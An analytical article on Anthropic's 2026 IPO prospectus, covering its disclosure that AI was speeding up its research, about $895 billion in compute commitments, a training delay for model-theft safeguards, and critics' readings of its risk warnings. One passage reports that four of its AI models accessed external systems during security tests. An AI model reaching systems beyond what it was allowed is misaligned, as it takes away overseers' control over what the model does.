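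The law may also have made Anthropic more willing to declare a borderline case. If its estimate was close to two and it said nothing, investors could later have accused it of hiding the acceleration. If it announced the determination and the true figure turned out to be 1.8, few investors would have had a reason to sue. But the announcement was likely to attract attention from regulators and critics, which Anthropic would not have wanted just before its share sale. Nobody outside the company can tell how much either concern affected the decision.

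### The business case for faster research

Anthropic wants AI to speed up its research because it expects to compete on the quality of its models. Mowshowitz interpreted the October S-1 to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot achieve recursive self-improvement. Investors therefore face two risks. Anthropic may lose track of what it is building if it relies more on AI for research, but its competitors may overtake it if it relies less on AI.

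Anthropic also warns in the prospectus about relying on AI. Carpenter quotes the company as saying that a flaw in current models "could propagate into the next versions", compounding over generations in ways that might be hard to detect or fix. The warning appears on page 28 of the October S-1, two pages after the risk factors begin. Companies often put the risks they consider most important first, so the warning's position is some evidence that Anthropic took it seriously.

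#### Commitments of about $895 billion

Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's report on the November 2 amendment. The October version left the total blank. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

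The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate ($17 billion × 4 = $68 billion). If Anthropic spread the payments evenly over their term of about two decades, which it probably will not, it would owe around $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of that revenue.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to make long commitments. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It also had plenty of money. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but expected the company to need even more compute than it had already ordered.

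These contracts put pressure on Anthropic to keep growing, and better models are one way to grow. The contracts do not show how much of the computing power will go into research. Anthropic also needs it to run Claude for paying customers, and could use some of it for that during a pause in training.

#### A training delay for security

Anthropic also gave investors an example of safety work slowing the company down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining a new frontier model while it strengthened its protections against model-weight theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported the same delay on October 26, so the first public version of the prospectus included it, and Anthropic disclosed it before announcing a training delay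 on November 30.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned that safety measures like this could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay is better evidence of how Anthropic behaves than a general promise to put safety first, because Anthropic had to give something up for it. But a company also has a commercial reason to stop competitors stealing its most valuable asset, so the delay does not show that Anthropic would wait as long for a safety measure that protected only the public.

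### Did Anthropic play down the danger or advertise it?

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger in the October S-1. Other critics suspect that the company's warnings help sell its products by making them sound powerful.

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". He objected to its use of the passive voice when it briefly mentioned existential risk, and thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Carpenter mocked the filing's "playful euphemisms and comical understatements". In one such passage, Anthropic wrote that flaws might compound across generations of models, and then that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected."

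Risk factors are supposed to explain what could make an investment lose value, so a lawyer writing about the end of civilisation has to explain what it would mean for the shares, which is bound to sound odd. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied this before the filing appeared, with a risk factor that offered "no guarantee" that the company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic did mention existential risks in the real filing. Radar Digital reports that it also disclosed incidents in which four of its AI models had accessed external systems during security tests.

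This reply explains the dry tone better than it explains the missing facts. The rules did not prevent Anthropic from writing in October that it had already failed to notice an acceleration. If it knew this at the time, Mowshowitz's criticism was justified on that point. Anthropic strengthened the passage twice after he published his comments on October 28, so the criticism applies less to the later versions. The version he was reading also told investors about the training delay, which counts against his view that Anthropic was hiding its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

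There is also some reason to suspect that the warning promotes the company. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that talking about existential risk was "unusually cheap" for Anthropic for five years. It set the company apart from its competitors and attracted employees, such as a researcher named Coxon, who joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. A warning that AI is rapidly speeding up research could similarly appeal to investors, because it implies that better products will arrive sooner.

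The main reply, given in the same article, is that a company is legally liable for the statements it makes to potential investors in a prospectus. Section 11 covers exaggeration as well as understatement, so if Anthropic had invented an acceleration to raise the share price, buyers could sue when the price fell. This protection is weaker for vague statements, though, and Anthropic gave no figure for the acceleration.

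The wording is also a poor fit for advertising. A company trying to impress investors might boast that its research had doubled in speed, but it would gain little by adding that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time. Anthropic proposed a price for its shares a week after the determination and eventually sold them for more. Its disclosures did not put off enough buyers to prevent that higher price, but the price does not show whether investors welcomed the news about faster research, ignored it or never read it.
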